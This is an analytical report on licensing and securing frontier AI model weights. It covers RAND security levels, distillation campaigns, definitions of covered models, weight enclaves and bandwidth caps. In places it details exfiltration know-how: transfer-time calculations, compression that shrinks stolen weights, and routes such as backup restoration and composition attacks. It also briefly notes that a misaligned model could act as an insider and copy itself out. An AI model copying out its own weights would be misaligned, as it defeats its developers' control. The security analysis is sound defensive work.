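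| 1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection, monitoring of key devices | Reads the full recipe in an internal repository open to all staff |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | Sharing only with those who need to know, encrypted devices, exit procedures for departing staff | Gets a summary if the managers agree |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments enforced by software, an insider-threat program, no personal devices or removable drives | Gets a summary without the techniques, through a logged channel |
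| 4 | Leading state hackers in standard operations | Separate encryption for each compartment, approval by two people, soundproof rooms, travel limits, exit searches | Gets a summary with a hidden marker that would identify her copy if it leaked |
| 5 | Leading states in top-priority operations | Physically separate sites and suppliers, government-style clearances, no remote work, possibly living quarters on site | Gets the summary on a physical drive, without learning who works on the recipe |

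The study explains what each level requires and leaves the choice of level to developers. The lowest two resemble ordinary good practice and cost little. Level 3 starts to slow work down, and reaching the top two would change how a company operates and might require government help. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the value of expensive physical measures. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most from intelligence considered them essential for defending against states.

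A license can require the developer to keep a register of its most valuable secrets, compartmentalize each one and show who has access, because an inspector cannot search for an idea that nobody has written down. The developer would have to propose the entries, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights deserve protection. Each entry would also need an expiry date, because a secret loses its value once rivals discover the same method independently. Under the study's approach, a developer can protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2, and a license could allow the same. Whether secrecy law could restrict research ideas directly is a separate question.

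### Distillation, or acquisition without a stolen file

Distillation, or training a new model on the original model's answers, also lets a rival acquire some of the original's abilities without copying any of the developer's files. How capable the new model becomes depends partly on how many answers the rival can collect and how much computing power it has, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an industry brief from the Frontier Model Forum. The original model's safeguards may not carry over to the new one.

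US companies have made such accusations since early 2025, when OpenAI began drawing attention to the practice. In a memo to a House committee on February 12, 2026, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models (TechInformed, *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*). Eleven days later, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting another 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*).

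The US government made its own accusations in September, in the warning from the NSA, CISA and the FBI. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of running distillation campaigns against US AI companies (WaterISAC, *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). They dated the campaigns to at least late 2024 and called them the core of the companies' development strategy (Paganini, *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

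Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), also from September, gives much larger counts.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

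China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on September 9. It said they lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic agrees that the technique itself is legitimate. Its complaint is about fake accounts, stolen payment details and a lack of permission, which the ministry's point about the technique does not address. The counts come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the dispute and supports limits on chip exports to China. They also measure how much the companies collected, not how much of their models' ability came from Claude.

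In October, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing around open-weight models, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. Harrigan fears that rivals can stay six to twelve months behind American companies while spending 5 to 10 percent as much.

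A US license could not bind a company in China that does not need one. It also could not require a licensee to prevent distillation completely, because any useful answer can serve as training material. It could require the licensee to verify its customers, look for accounts that act together, withhold the model's raw reasoning and warn other developers. Anthropic reports that Zhipu stopped trying to distill Anthropic's Fable model after safeguards made the attack less effective, then switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. If so, one developer's defenses may only divert the attack to another developer, which is a reason to apply the rule to all licensees. Anthropic also saw no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which the public cannot use. The duties to limit distillation belong in a clause on customer access, separate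 from the rules on guarding files.

### Three ways to decide which models count

Training compute is the easiest test to apply, because a developer can calculate it before a run begins. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training text, and then by six. A model that uses 1 trillion weights for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would need

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations,

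slightly more than the threshold in the American laws. But a fixed number goes out of date. If methods continued to improve threefold each year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model in two years with a ninth of the computing, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

Compute is also a poor test for derived models, because fine-tuning and distillation can take far less of it than the original training. California's SB 53 adds the compute used for fine-tuning to that of the original run. The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million.

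A capability test measures what a thief would gain from a model, however the developer made it. Testers should remove the model's refusals first, as a thief would. The weakness is that results arrive only once there is a model to steal. Developers also have a reason to test half-heartedly if a low score spares them expensive security.

The third test, descent, covers any model the developer made from a covered one. This includes fine-tuned versions, compressed copies and add-ons, and the developer's records can settle most cases. The test misses checkpoints, because the final model is made from them. It also covers too much, since a tiny model distilled from a covered one would need the same protection, and so would any model distilled from that one.

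### A definition and a worked example

A rule can combine the three by letting capability decide and using compute and descent to determine which models get protection before anyone has tested them. It might read:

> A *covered model* is any model, including a checkpoint, that reaches the agency's published capability threshold when tested without safeguards. Until such tests show that a model falls below the threshold, its developer must also treat it as covered if (a) the developer has used, or plans to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, counting the training of any model whose weights it builds on; or (b) the developer made it by altering a covered model's weights or by training it mainly on a covered model's outputs. The *protected assets* are the unpublished weights of covered models, whole or in part and in any format; add-on files that modify a covered model or would raise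 another model to the threshold; keys that decrypt any of these; enough stored outputs of a covered model to train another; the code and data for training a covered model, which are protected against tampering; and the algorithmic secrets on a register that the agency has approved.

Protection would begin with the first checkpoint of a large run. The developer would have to prove that a model is harmless enough to exempt, which fits the burden of proof in a license. The meaning of "mainly" would still be disputed, because many training sets contain some text written by AI.

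Suppose a developer has trained a model called X with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the agency has set its threshold at 60 points on a 100-point test. The developer holds ten assets.

| Asset | More than 10²⁶ operations? | 60 points or more? | Descends from X? | Protected under the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights of X | Yes | Yes (72) | Yes, X itself | Yes |
| Checkpoint 30 percent of the way through training | No (9 × 10²⁵) | Yes (61) | No | Yes |
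| X fine-tuned for legal work | Yes | Yes (71) | Yes | Yes |
| Add-on file that removes X's refusals | No | Cannot run alone | Yes | Yes |
| Compressed copy of X | Yes | Yes (69) | Yes | Yes |
| Phone assistant distilled from X | No (5 × 10²³) | No (22) | Yes | No |
| Mid-sized model distilled from X | No (2 × 10²⁵) | Yes (63) | Yes | Yes |
| Older model, trained separately | Yes (1.2 × 10²⁶) | No (48) | No | No |
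| Key that decrypts X | Not a model | Not a model | Not a model | Yes |
| Unpublished training recipe | Not a model | Not a model | Not a model | Yes, if on the register |

The three tests give the same result for only three assets: the final weights, the fine-tuned version and the compressed copy. A compute test alone would leave the checkpoint and the mid-sized student unprotected while protecting an older model of little use to a thief. A descent test alone would require the same protection for the phone assistant as for X. A capability test alone would not settle whether to protect the add-on. No test of models can cover the key or the recipe, so the definition has to name those assets separately.

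The mid-sized student is the model most likely to be misclassified, because it scores only three points above the threshold and careless testing could easily put it below. Before exempting a model that scores so close to the threshold, the agency would need to repeat the tests itself and try to raise the score by fine-tuning the model, as a thief would.

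## Graded security levels

After deciding which models to cover, an agency has to specify how strongly they must be protected. The usual terms come from RAND's 2024 study of model weights, which set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest attacker it is likely to stop. Rating a company at SL3 is therefore a prediction about which attackers would fail to steal its weights, regardless of the security products it has bought.

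### How RAND built the scale

RAND's researchers first sorted attackers' operations into five grades by staff, skill, time, budget and existing access. The budget covers only the operation, so a state that already owns hacking tools and listening posts can do far more with $10 million than a gang starting from nothing. The table gives the size of each operation, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues restate it, and some of the security measures that RAND adds at the matching level.

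| Level | Attacker to stop | Rough size of the operation | Examples of measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Access controls and logs, multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
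| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with extensive access | Software interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Limits built into hardware, encryption of weights even while in use, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
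| SL5 | Leading states in top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, years, up to $1 billion, plus access developed over decades | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The steps between levels are uneven. The attacker's budget grows tenfold from SL3 to SL4 and a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5. At SL4 the attacker also gains a government's help, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones.

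RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, distinct methods that bring a thief closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four cover familiar kinds of hacking: running unauthorized code, stealing login credentials, breaking the access control system and going around it. The other five cover weaknesses specific to AI systems; eavesdropping and similar ways into protected networks; physical intrusion; compromised suppliers; and the recruitment or coercion of people. RAND found real cases of most of the methods and included a few others because experts considered them likely or vouched for cases that are not public. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights through a forgotten copy.

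RAND then interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies, about which attackers could use which methods. It scored each combination of attacker and method from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility). Each score estimates the chance that a single operation of that grade could carry out the method against an average technology company with SL1 defenses. The method counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them would take further steps.

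The scores then determined where each defense belongs. A measure against a given method enters the scale at

level = the lowest grade of attacker that scores above 1 for that method.

Suppose a method scored 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5 for the five grades of attacker. The first attackers who could plausibly use it are state hackers in standard operations, so the defense against it would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 methods followed this general pattern: they were out of reach for the lower three grades but feasible for states. A company that plans only for criminals may have overlooked them. RAND adjusted the resulting lists in further rounds of consultation, partly to add backup layers in case one defense fails.

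A license should also apply its required security level wherever covered weights are present. RAND considered five settings in which a company has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, service to customers, and installation at another organization. If a developer kept its finished model at SL3 while its researchers worked with near-final checkpoints at SL1, a thief would target the researchers' checkpoints.

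### How far expert judgment can carry a legal standard

The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers and about the measures for SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about details at SL3 and about basic questions at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, so an average of their scores hides the disagreement.

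The averages were also informal. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a calculation. Since a score just above 1 is enough to include a defense, a modest shift in opinion could move an expensive measure up or down a level.

Nor can anyone easily check the estimates against experience. RAND's national security interviewees said that the public never learns of the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states, so a count of known cases would make such attacks look rarer and harder than they are. The scores also describe single operations. If 20 independent operations in a year each had a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

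1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

A company could thus be likely to stop any particular attack and still be likely to lose its weights within the year.

The grades will also become outdated. RAND measured attackers by headcount and budget in 2024, before AI agents could do much of a hacker's work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security blogger's commentary, identifies AI's offensive cyber abilities as the biggest cause of changes in the company's report, including in its appendix on weight security. If ten people with good AI tools can now do what took 100, defending against criminals may require a measure that RAND placed at SL4.

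Agencies often base rules on expert judgment, and US courts generally accept this if the agency explains its reasoning and evidence. RAND's work could support a rule at SL2 or SL3, where the experts mostly agreed. For SL4 and SL5, an agency would need better evidence, probably including secret intelligence on what states have actually done. RAND says its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". An agency that adopted them would have to turn entries such as "increased guarding" into duties an inspector could check, and revise the list regularly.

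### The SL5 draft standard

The most detailed attempt to turn one of RAND's levels into a standard is the SL5 draft that Thiergart and colleagues published as version 0.1 in March 2026. It assumes an attacker of RAND's highest grade, the 1,000 experts with up to $1 billion. By 2028 or 2029, the task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first version therefore concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings, specialized chips and a vetted workforce.

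The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls. Many controls in the catalog contain blanks for the organization to fill in. One, for example, calls for entrances with two sets of interlocking doors at locations the organization chooses. The overlay requires them at every entrance and exit of the rooms that house SL5 systems, and adds guidance about locks and sensors. Companies and auditors who know the catalog can easily see what is new, and an agency could adopt the overlay's controls by reference. But the overlay leaves some blanks empty and omits most of the ordinary controls that SL5 also needs. Later versions are meant to build on the Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information.

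Unlike RAND's study, the draft also aims to protect models and research from tampering and keep them available to the developer. It focuses on a company close to fully automating AI research. It calls for five tiers of staff vetting and an isolated network with enclaves for the weights. It also notes that a misaligned model could act as an insider and copy itself out, but it contains no measures specifically for that danger.

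Several of its open questions would matter to a licensing agency:

- The task force does not know whether private vetting is good enough against states, or whether the government has to take part.
- Nobody can yet reliably detect data that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model, and the draft concedes that the best available defenses are insufficient.
- Long-distance links between sites may not be securable. Large transfers would then have to travel on encrypted physical media, which could rule out training one model across several data centers.
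- Chips with the necessary protections may not arrive in time. Commercial designs do not aim to withstand physical attacks, and chipmakers need years to change them.

The draft also lets a company's own chief security officer or site manager certify that its secure rooms meet the standard, and raises the question of whether such self-certification means much. An agency could settle that question by certifying the rooms itself. It should also consider that the people acknowledged for helping to write the draft include the head of security at OpenAI and the deputy head of security at Anthropic. Their involvement makes the measures more practical, but it gives future licensees a say in how strict the requirements will be.

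### What developers promise and where they stand

Anthropic's promises use the company's own scale, and its "ASL-3" standard is easy to confuse with SL3. Anthropic (2026), the page that tracks versions of the company's safety policy, lists the controls planned for ASL-3 in October 2024. They include approval by several people before anyone gets access to weights, an insider-threat program, and decoy weights to expose intruders, all of which have counterparts in RAND's SL3 benchmark. But since May 2025 ASL-3 has not covered sophisticated or state-compromised insiders, whereas before that Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". SL3 covers insiders with significant access, such as a senior member of the research team, so a company can satisfy ASL-3 in full without reaching SL3.

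Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026. In the July version of the policy (2026), it promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It mentions SL4 only in recommendations for the whole industry, for models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons and models that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

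GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains the company's argument that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a developer that kept them alone might fall behind less careful rivals. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that almost no meaningful commitments on model releases remain, since Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides what counts as one. Anthropic makes a firmer commitment for cases where it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. It says it will then delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, though it also judges whether it has such a lead.

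A license would remove much of the competitive reason for holding back on security, at least among the companies it covered. The policy says the recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all frontier developers and judged their arguments.

Other developers' frameworks vary in how easily they can be compared with RAND's scale. Google DeepMind used the scale directly in its September 2025 framework, recommending SL2 for models that give serious help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can automate it. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI described a "High" security standard as a set of practices, without naming a RAND level, and said it would halt development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. Meta promised in its February 2025 framework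 to protect its riskiest models against hacking and theft, but only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. In August 2025, xAI said its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker, which, if true, would put it near SL3 against outsiders.

These are promises and companies' descriptions of themselves. Outside estimates of actual levels are few and rough. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, the task force's co-leader, Thiergart (2025), estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. The reviews reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, an assessment Anthropic disputes.

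The two estimates suggest that the companies' security levels changed little in a year and a half, though the estimates come from different assessors and neither is a published audit. The companies may still have improved their defenses considerably. Because the levels depend on what attackers can do, a company whose defenses improve only as fast as attackers' capabilities stays at the same level.

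Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) sets a goal of completing a "strong majority" of a list of major security improvements by July 2027. The company treats such goals as public targets, not hard commitments, and says it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. A licensing agency would need that assurance, or at least evidence to judge the effectiveness for itself.

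### A list of controls or an outcome

A license condition can require specific controls, such as two approvals for certain commands, or an outcome, such as stopping crime syndicates and insiders. RAND's scheme combines the two, since each level has a definition that states the outcome and a benchmark list of controls. RAND warns that a company can follow a flexible framework and still be insecure, while a prescriptive framework can distract a company from its own weak points.

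Dual authorization shows how each version can fail. The SL5 draft takes this control from the NIST catalog. It requires two authorized people to approve a sensitive command before a system carries it out. Both the catalog and the draft let the organization decide which commands are sensitive.

A licensee might require two approvals for the command that exports weights. An inspector who tries the command would see that it needs a second approval and mark the control as met. But if the company left backup restoration off its list of sensitive commands, a single administrator could restore last night's backup to another machine and copy the weights from there. The export control may also fail if the second approver receives 80 requests a day and approves them all without reading them.

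Suppose the license instead requires that no single employee be able to take the weights. The company hires a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, and gives them an engineer's account for two weeks. To avoid disrupting its service, it forbids them to touch the backups. They fail to get the weights, and the company reports that it has met the requirement, even though the administrator can still take the weights from the backup.

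Even when red-team tests are run honestly, a few failed attacks are weak evidence that a system is secure. If a red team fails in five independent attempts, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Showing that the chance is below 5 percent would take 59 failures in a row. That is impractical at SL4, where one realistic attempt could involve 100 specialists for a year and cost up to $10 million. An agency that requires an outcome at the higher levels will in practice be judging an argument about the system's design, supported by a few tests.

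With a list of required measures, a company knows in advance what it must spend, and an inspector with ordinary training can check compliance. The main weakness of a list is that a company can comply with every item and still lose its weights to theft. Under an outcome standard, a company whose weights are stolen will say that the thief was a top-priority state operation, stronger than the attacker named in the license, and the agency may never learn who it was.

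The two forms work better together. The license could make the outcome the duty and a list of controls the minimum, and state that completing the list does not prove the outcome. The licensee would then have to explain how a thief of the named grade might reach the weights by each route and what would stop the attempt. In the example, that explanation should reveal the backups, because RAND's 38 methods include the use of less secure copies. The agency could also bar the licensee from excluding any system that holds covered weights from testing. However well the license is worded, security requirements are only one of the four elements of a working regime that RAND identified in a study of nuclear, chemical and health care rules. The others are capable institutions, checks on compliance and enforcement.

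### Whether anyone can reach SL5

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". It did not think a company using off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its examples of breached organizations included US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. RAND also defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. Levels 1 to 4 describe systems that "can likely" stop their attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the operations it is meant to withstand.

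The case for optimism is that these failures mostly involved large, connected and complicated systems, and a developer can build something smaller. Thiergart argues for radically simpler systems with fewer points of attack. She also thinks SL5, unlike the levels below it, needs government and industry to work together. She lists obstacles that more engineering will not remove: many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens, government clearances take too long for the industry, and leading engineers do not want to move to a remote desert data center. In 2025 she thought the effort was about three years late but could still succeed.

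RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes making the problem smaller with purpose-built SL5 facilities that only run finished models. Data would pass between strictly separated parts of the system, in places over links that can physically carry it in only one direction, and engineers would use mathematical proofs to check critical components. Operators would have to accept limited connectivity and software they could not freely change. These limits might suit a government customer, but would be hard to accept for a company that serves millions of people and changes its software every day.

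Anthropic's experience suggests that isolation is difficult but achievable. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records a February plan to simulate the company's main workflows under extreme security. In May, the company postponed the first phase and said early discussions had made it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments, had begun putting some of the controls into production, and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It had mostly tested how much the controls would reduce productivity, and had postponed the matching physical security. This is progress on one component of SL5, but it gives little evidence about whether the full set of protections would survive a top-priority attack.

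How much the dispute matters depends on which models need SL5. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for models that can automate AI research. For Thiergart and colleagues, the main reason to build SL5 is a company approaching that point. A comment on *The Checklist*, a LessWrong post about what success at AI safety will involve, likewise argues that systems able to speed up AI progress more than fivefold need at least SL5. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. On the task force's timetable, SL5 would be available one or two years later.

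Such models may be easier to isolate than today's products. The SL5 draft predicts that their value will come increasingly from research inside the company and less from sales, so a developer could keep its best research model off the internet and sell a weaker one. But its researchers would still work more slowly, since they could no longer move code and data freely in and out of the isolated system.

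Requiring SL5 today would amount to a ban on covered models, but if a license ignored SL5, developers would have no reason to start on the work that takes longest. An agency could require SL3 within a short period and SL4 by a fixed date, while making licensees prepare for SL5 by choosing suitable sites, ordering chips with the right protections and testing isolated networks. Preparations that fell short of SL5 would still have some value if they meant that theft required a top-priority operation, because a state can mount only a few of those and most other thieves can't mount any.

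## Technical limits on access to weights

Chips have to read a model's weights every time it produces a word, so a developer cannot lock the weights away completely, but people seldom need to see them. Most technical limits therefore let approved machines compute with the weights while preventing everyone, including the developer's own staff, from taking a copy of the file.

### Where the weights go

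During training, the developer divides the model among thousands of accelerators, the specialized chips that do AI calculations. Each accelerator holds some of the weights, works out changes to them and exchanges results with the others, often every few seconds. At intervals the training program saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, to storage. Engineers can monitor the error rate and replace failed machines without opening a checkpoint.

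Researchers then fine-tune the model, test it, and do interpretability research, which tries to explain the model's behavior from its internal numbers. Employees and AI agents inside the company often begin using the model long before customers do. When the model goes on sale, the developer copies it to inference servers, which may be in many data centers, some owned by cloud companies.

| Stage | What must read the weights | What people need | What has to leave the protected machines |
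|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Thousands of accelerators and the checkpoint storage | Progress measurements, control of the run | Little, unless the run spans several sites |
| Research | Accelerators running tests, fine-tuning and interpretability tools | Results, sometimes individual weights | Measurements and charts |
| Internal use | A few inference servers | Answers | Text and code |
| Service to customers | Many inference servers | Answers | Everything customers ask for |

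People have a good reason to look at the weights themselves only at the research stage, so a license could forbid it at the other stages with little downside.

### Fewer copies and narrower interfaces

Each extra copy of the weights has to be defended. For Security Level 3 (SL3), RAND recommends storing copies in a small number of centrally managed locations, on machines used for nothing else and not shared with other organizations. A developer might keep one copy for training, one for research and one for customers, and researchers could not make their own. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve a fixed number of copies for each new data center.

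Encryption protects copies of the weights in storage and in transit between machines. A thief who takes a disk cannot read them without the key. But ordinary servers decrypt the weights in memory to use them, so an intruder who controls a running server can read them there.

Researchers need some way to work with weights they cannot copy, and RAND describes three:

- The security team approves a few functions that are hard to abuse. For fine-tuning, a researcher could send inputs to the model, receive the results of its final layer and send back corrections.
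- Researchers run any code they like in a secure environment, but only a trickle of output can leave. RAND's example is 400 kilobytes an hour.
- Researchers work freely with the weights in a room whose computers have no outside connection, and guards keep storage devices from going in or out.

The approved functions need careful review. Even a function that returns only one weight per request can leak the whole model if a program calls it a trillion times. The output limit is more flexible and easier to check, while the sealed room allows the most freedom but is the hardest to expand.

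RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to have output-limited access, 50 to enter the sealed room and 20 to copy the weights. Some of its experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to a few dozen people at most, while others considered such cuts unnecessary or unworkable. Good interfaces make this dispute less important, since a person who can only use approved functions is less of a risk than one who can open the file.

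These limits mainly hinder interpretability and debugging. RAND notes that much of the popular software for both gives users full access to the weights and so fits none of the three arrangements. A license that required these arrangements immediately would interrupt research that partly serves safety, so developers would need time to rewrite their tools.

### Weight enclaves

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues puts every system that reads covered weights into a weight enclave, an isolated part of the network with its own restrictions. Training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability all take place inside it. Other research takes place outside, including experiments that AI models design and run, which the draft confines to machines with few privileges.

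Computers inside the enclave run only programs on an approved list, and staff must test and cryptographically sign each program before it can run. This stops an intruder from bringing in a copying tool, but it also rules out interactive coding, in which a researcher types a command, looks at the result and tries another. A researcher investigating an odd result inside a model might now try dozens of small variations in an afternoon. In an enclave, staff would have to test and sign each variation that the approved tools did not already allow.

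Each enclave must also fit in one facility, and the draft forbids direct network links between enclaves. Any transfer too large for the outbound limit would travel on encrypted drives.

### Chips that decrypt weights internally

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights even if an intruder takes over the host, the ordinary computer that feeds data to an accelerator. Approved code and isolation do not help in that case. In the version the SL5 draft calls for, each accelerator first proves through attestation that it is genuine and runs approved software. The weights then arrive encrypted. The accelerator blocks the host from the relevant part of its memory, decrypts the weights, does the calculation and encrypts whatever must leave before it lets the host back in. Accelerators also encrypt the data they send one another.

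In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, though it was not yet ready for production. It still needed work two years later. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what the field should work on. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth.

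The proposed module resembles the hardware security modules that banks use, which hold a cryptographic key, apply it on request and never release it. RAND recommended developing something similar for AI. This is harder to build because a key is only a few dozen bytes, while a frontier model takes up a terabyte or more and has to run at full speed.

Thiergart and colleagues identify gaps in current chips besides the lack of protection from physical attacks. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area in the host's main processor to isolate memory and check code, so they have no protection of their own if that processor fails. No current product prevents what the draft calls composition attacks, in which an intruder combines approved operations, each harmless alone, to leak data.

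The draft describes two promising defenses against composition attacks. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, removes the main processor from the trusted part of the system and has the accelerator's built-in software check that tasks run in an approved order. Alternatively, developers could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify each as a whole. This requires no help from chipmakers but makes the software more complicated. The draft leaves open whether either approach can handle real training and interpretability work.

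A license could already require developers to turn on their chips' built-in protections and, as the draft proposes, test a sample of new accelerators before accepting them. Complete protection will require new chip designs.

### What a bandwidth limit achieves

All of these defenses can fail. A hardware limit on outgoing data still works when they do, because the file is large and the thief has to get it out. The time a thief needs is

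time = bits in the stolen copy ÷ (bits per second on each channel × number of channels).

A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, copying it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 93 days, which gives the security team more time to notice the transfer.

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. RAND advises defenders to assume that 4 bits per weight are enough. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) warn that a stolen copy could be at least 16 times smaller than a normal one, or roughly 1 bit per weight. They showed this on a small model and extrapolated to larger ones. A thief can also use several channels at once, so the table includes 100 servers, each with its own limit of 1 megabit per second.

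| Copy of a one-trillion-weight model | One channel, 1 gigabit per second | One channel, 1 megabit per second | 100 channels, 1 megabit per second each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per weight | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 22 hours |
| 4 bits per weight | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 11 hours |
| 1 bit per weight | 17 minutes | 12 days | 2.8 hours |

The time needed to extract the weights can thus fall from three months to less than three hours without any server exceeding its limit. A license should therefore cap the total data leaving all systems that hold the weights, and the cap should assume that the copied weights are compressed.

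Caps on individual users can easily allow too much total output, as RAND's own figures show. RAND suggests keeping total output below 1 percent of the model's size per year, and a single outlet limited to 400 kilobytes an hour meets this target for a one-terabyte model. But RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. If all 50 used their full quotas, total output would be 600 gigabytes a year, more than the whole model at 4 bits per weight. An intruder who took over all 50 accounts could copy the model at that precision within ten months.

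An agency can set the limit by solving the formula for the transfer rate. Suppose it wants the theft of a model with one trillion weights to take at least five years, even at 1 bit per weight. The limit would then be about 6,300 bits per second, or 2.9 megabytes an hour. As plain text, that is almost half a million words an hour, about as much as 30 people could read in that time without a break.

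A limit on how fast data can leave the enclave would hardly affect employees who only read the model's answers, but AI agents that write large amounts of code would soon reach it. Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving the busiest systems inside the enclave, removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves, and having the protected model send only a plan for weaker models outside to carry out. Their draft sets no figure for the limit, which works only if the model is much larger than its useful output. Under the same limit, stealing an equally capable model a tenth the size would take a tenth of the time.

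Slow links disrupt training across several sites far more. Each exchange between sites can contain one number for every weight, making it as large as the model itself. If a link is slow enough that stealing the weights would take 93 days, an exchange of that size would take just as long, and ordinary training requires such exchanges constantly. The draft suggests one speculative alternative, a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which the sites combine their results once a day by physically transporting drives.

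### Why public services are harder to limit

A public service has to send out whatever its customers request. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) uses the example of a one-terabyte model whose servers send out about a terabyte a day. That traffic averages 93 megabits per second, nearly 15,000 times the internal limit calculated above. An intruder who could use all of it could copy the whole model out in about a day. Sending images, speech or video takes even more bandwidth.

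This helps explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some called them extremely useful and easy on legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and harmful. The favorable view can be right for a research enclave and the unfavorable one for a popular chatbot.

Sending less data would allow a tighter limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) describes reducing text to 3 or 4 percent of its original size by asking a model to rewrite its answers briefly and then compressing the result. If all the traffic in the example were text, the developer could lower the limit to about 3 megabits per second, and the theft would take about four weeks instead of one day.

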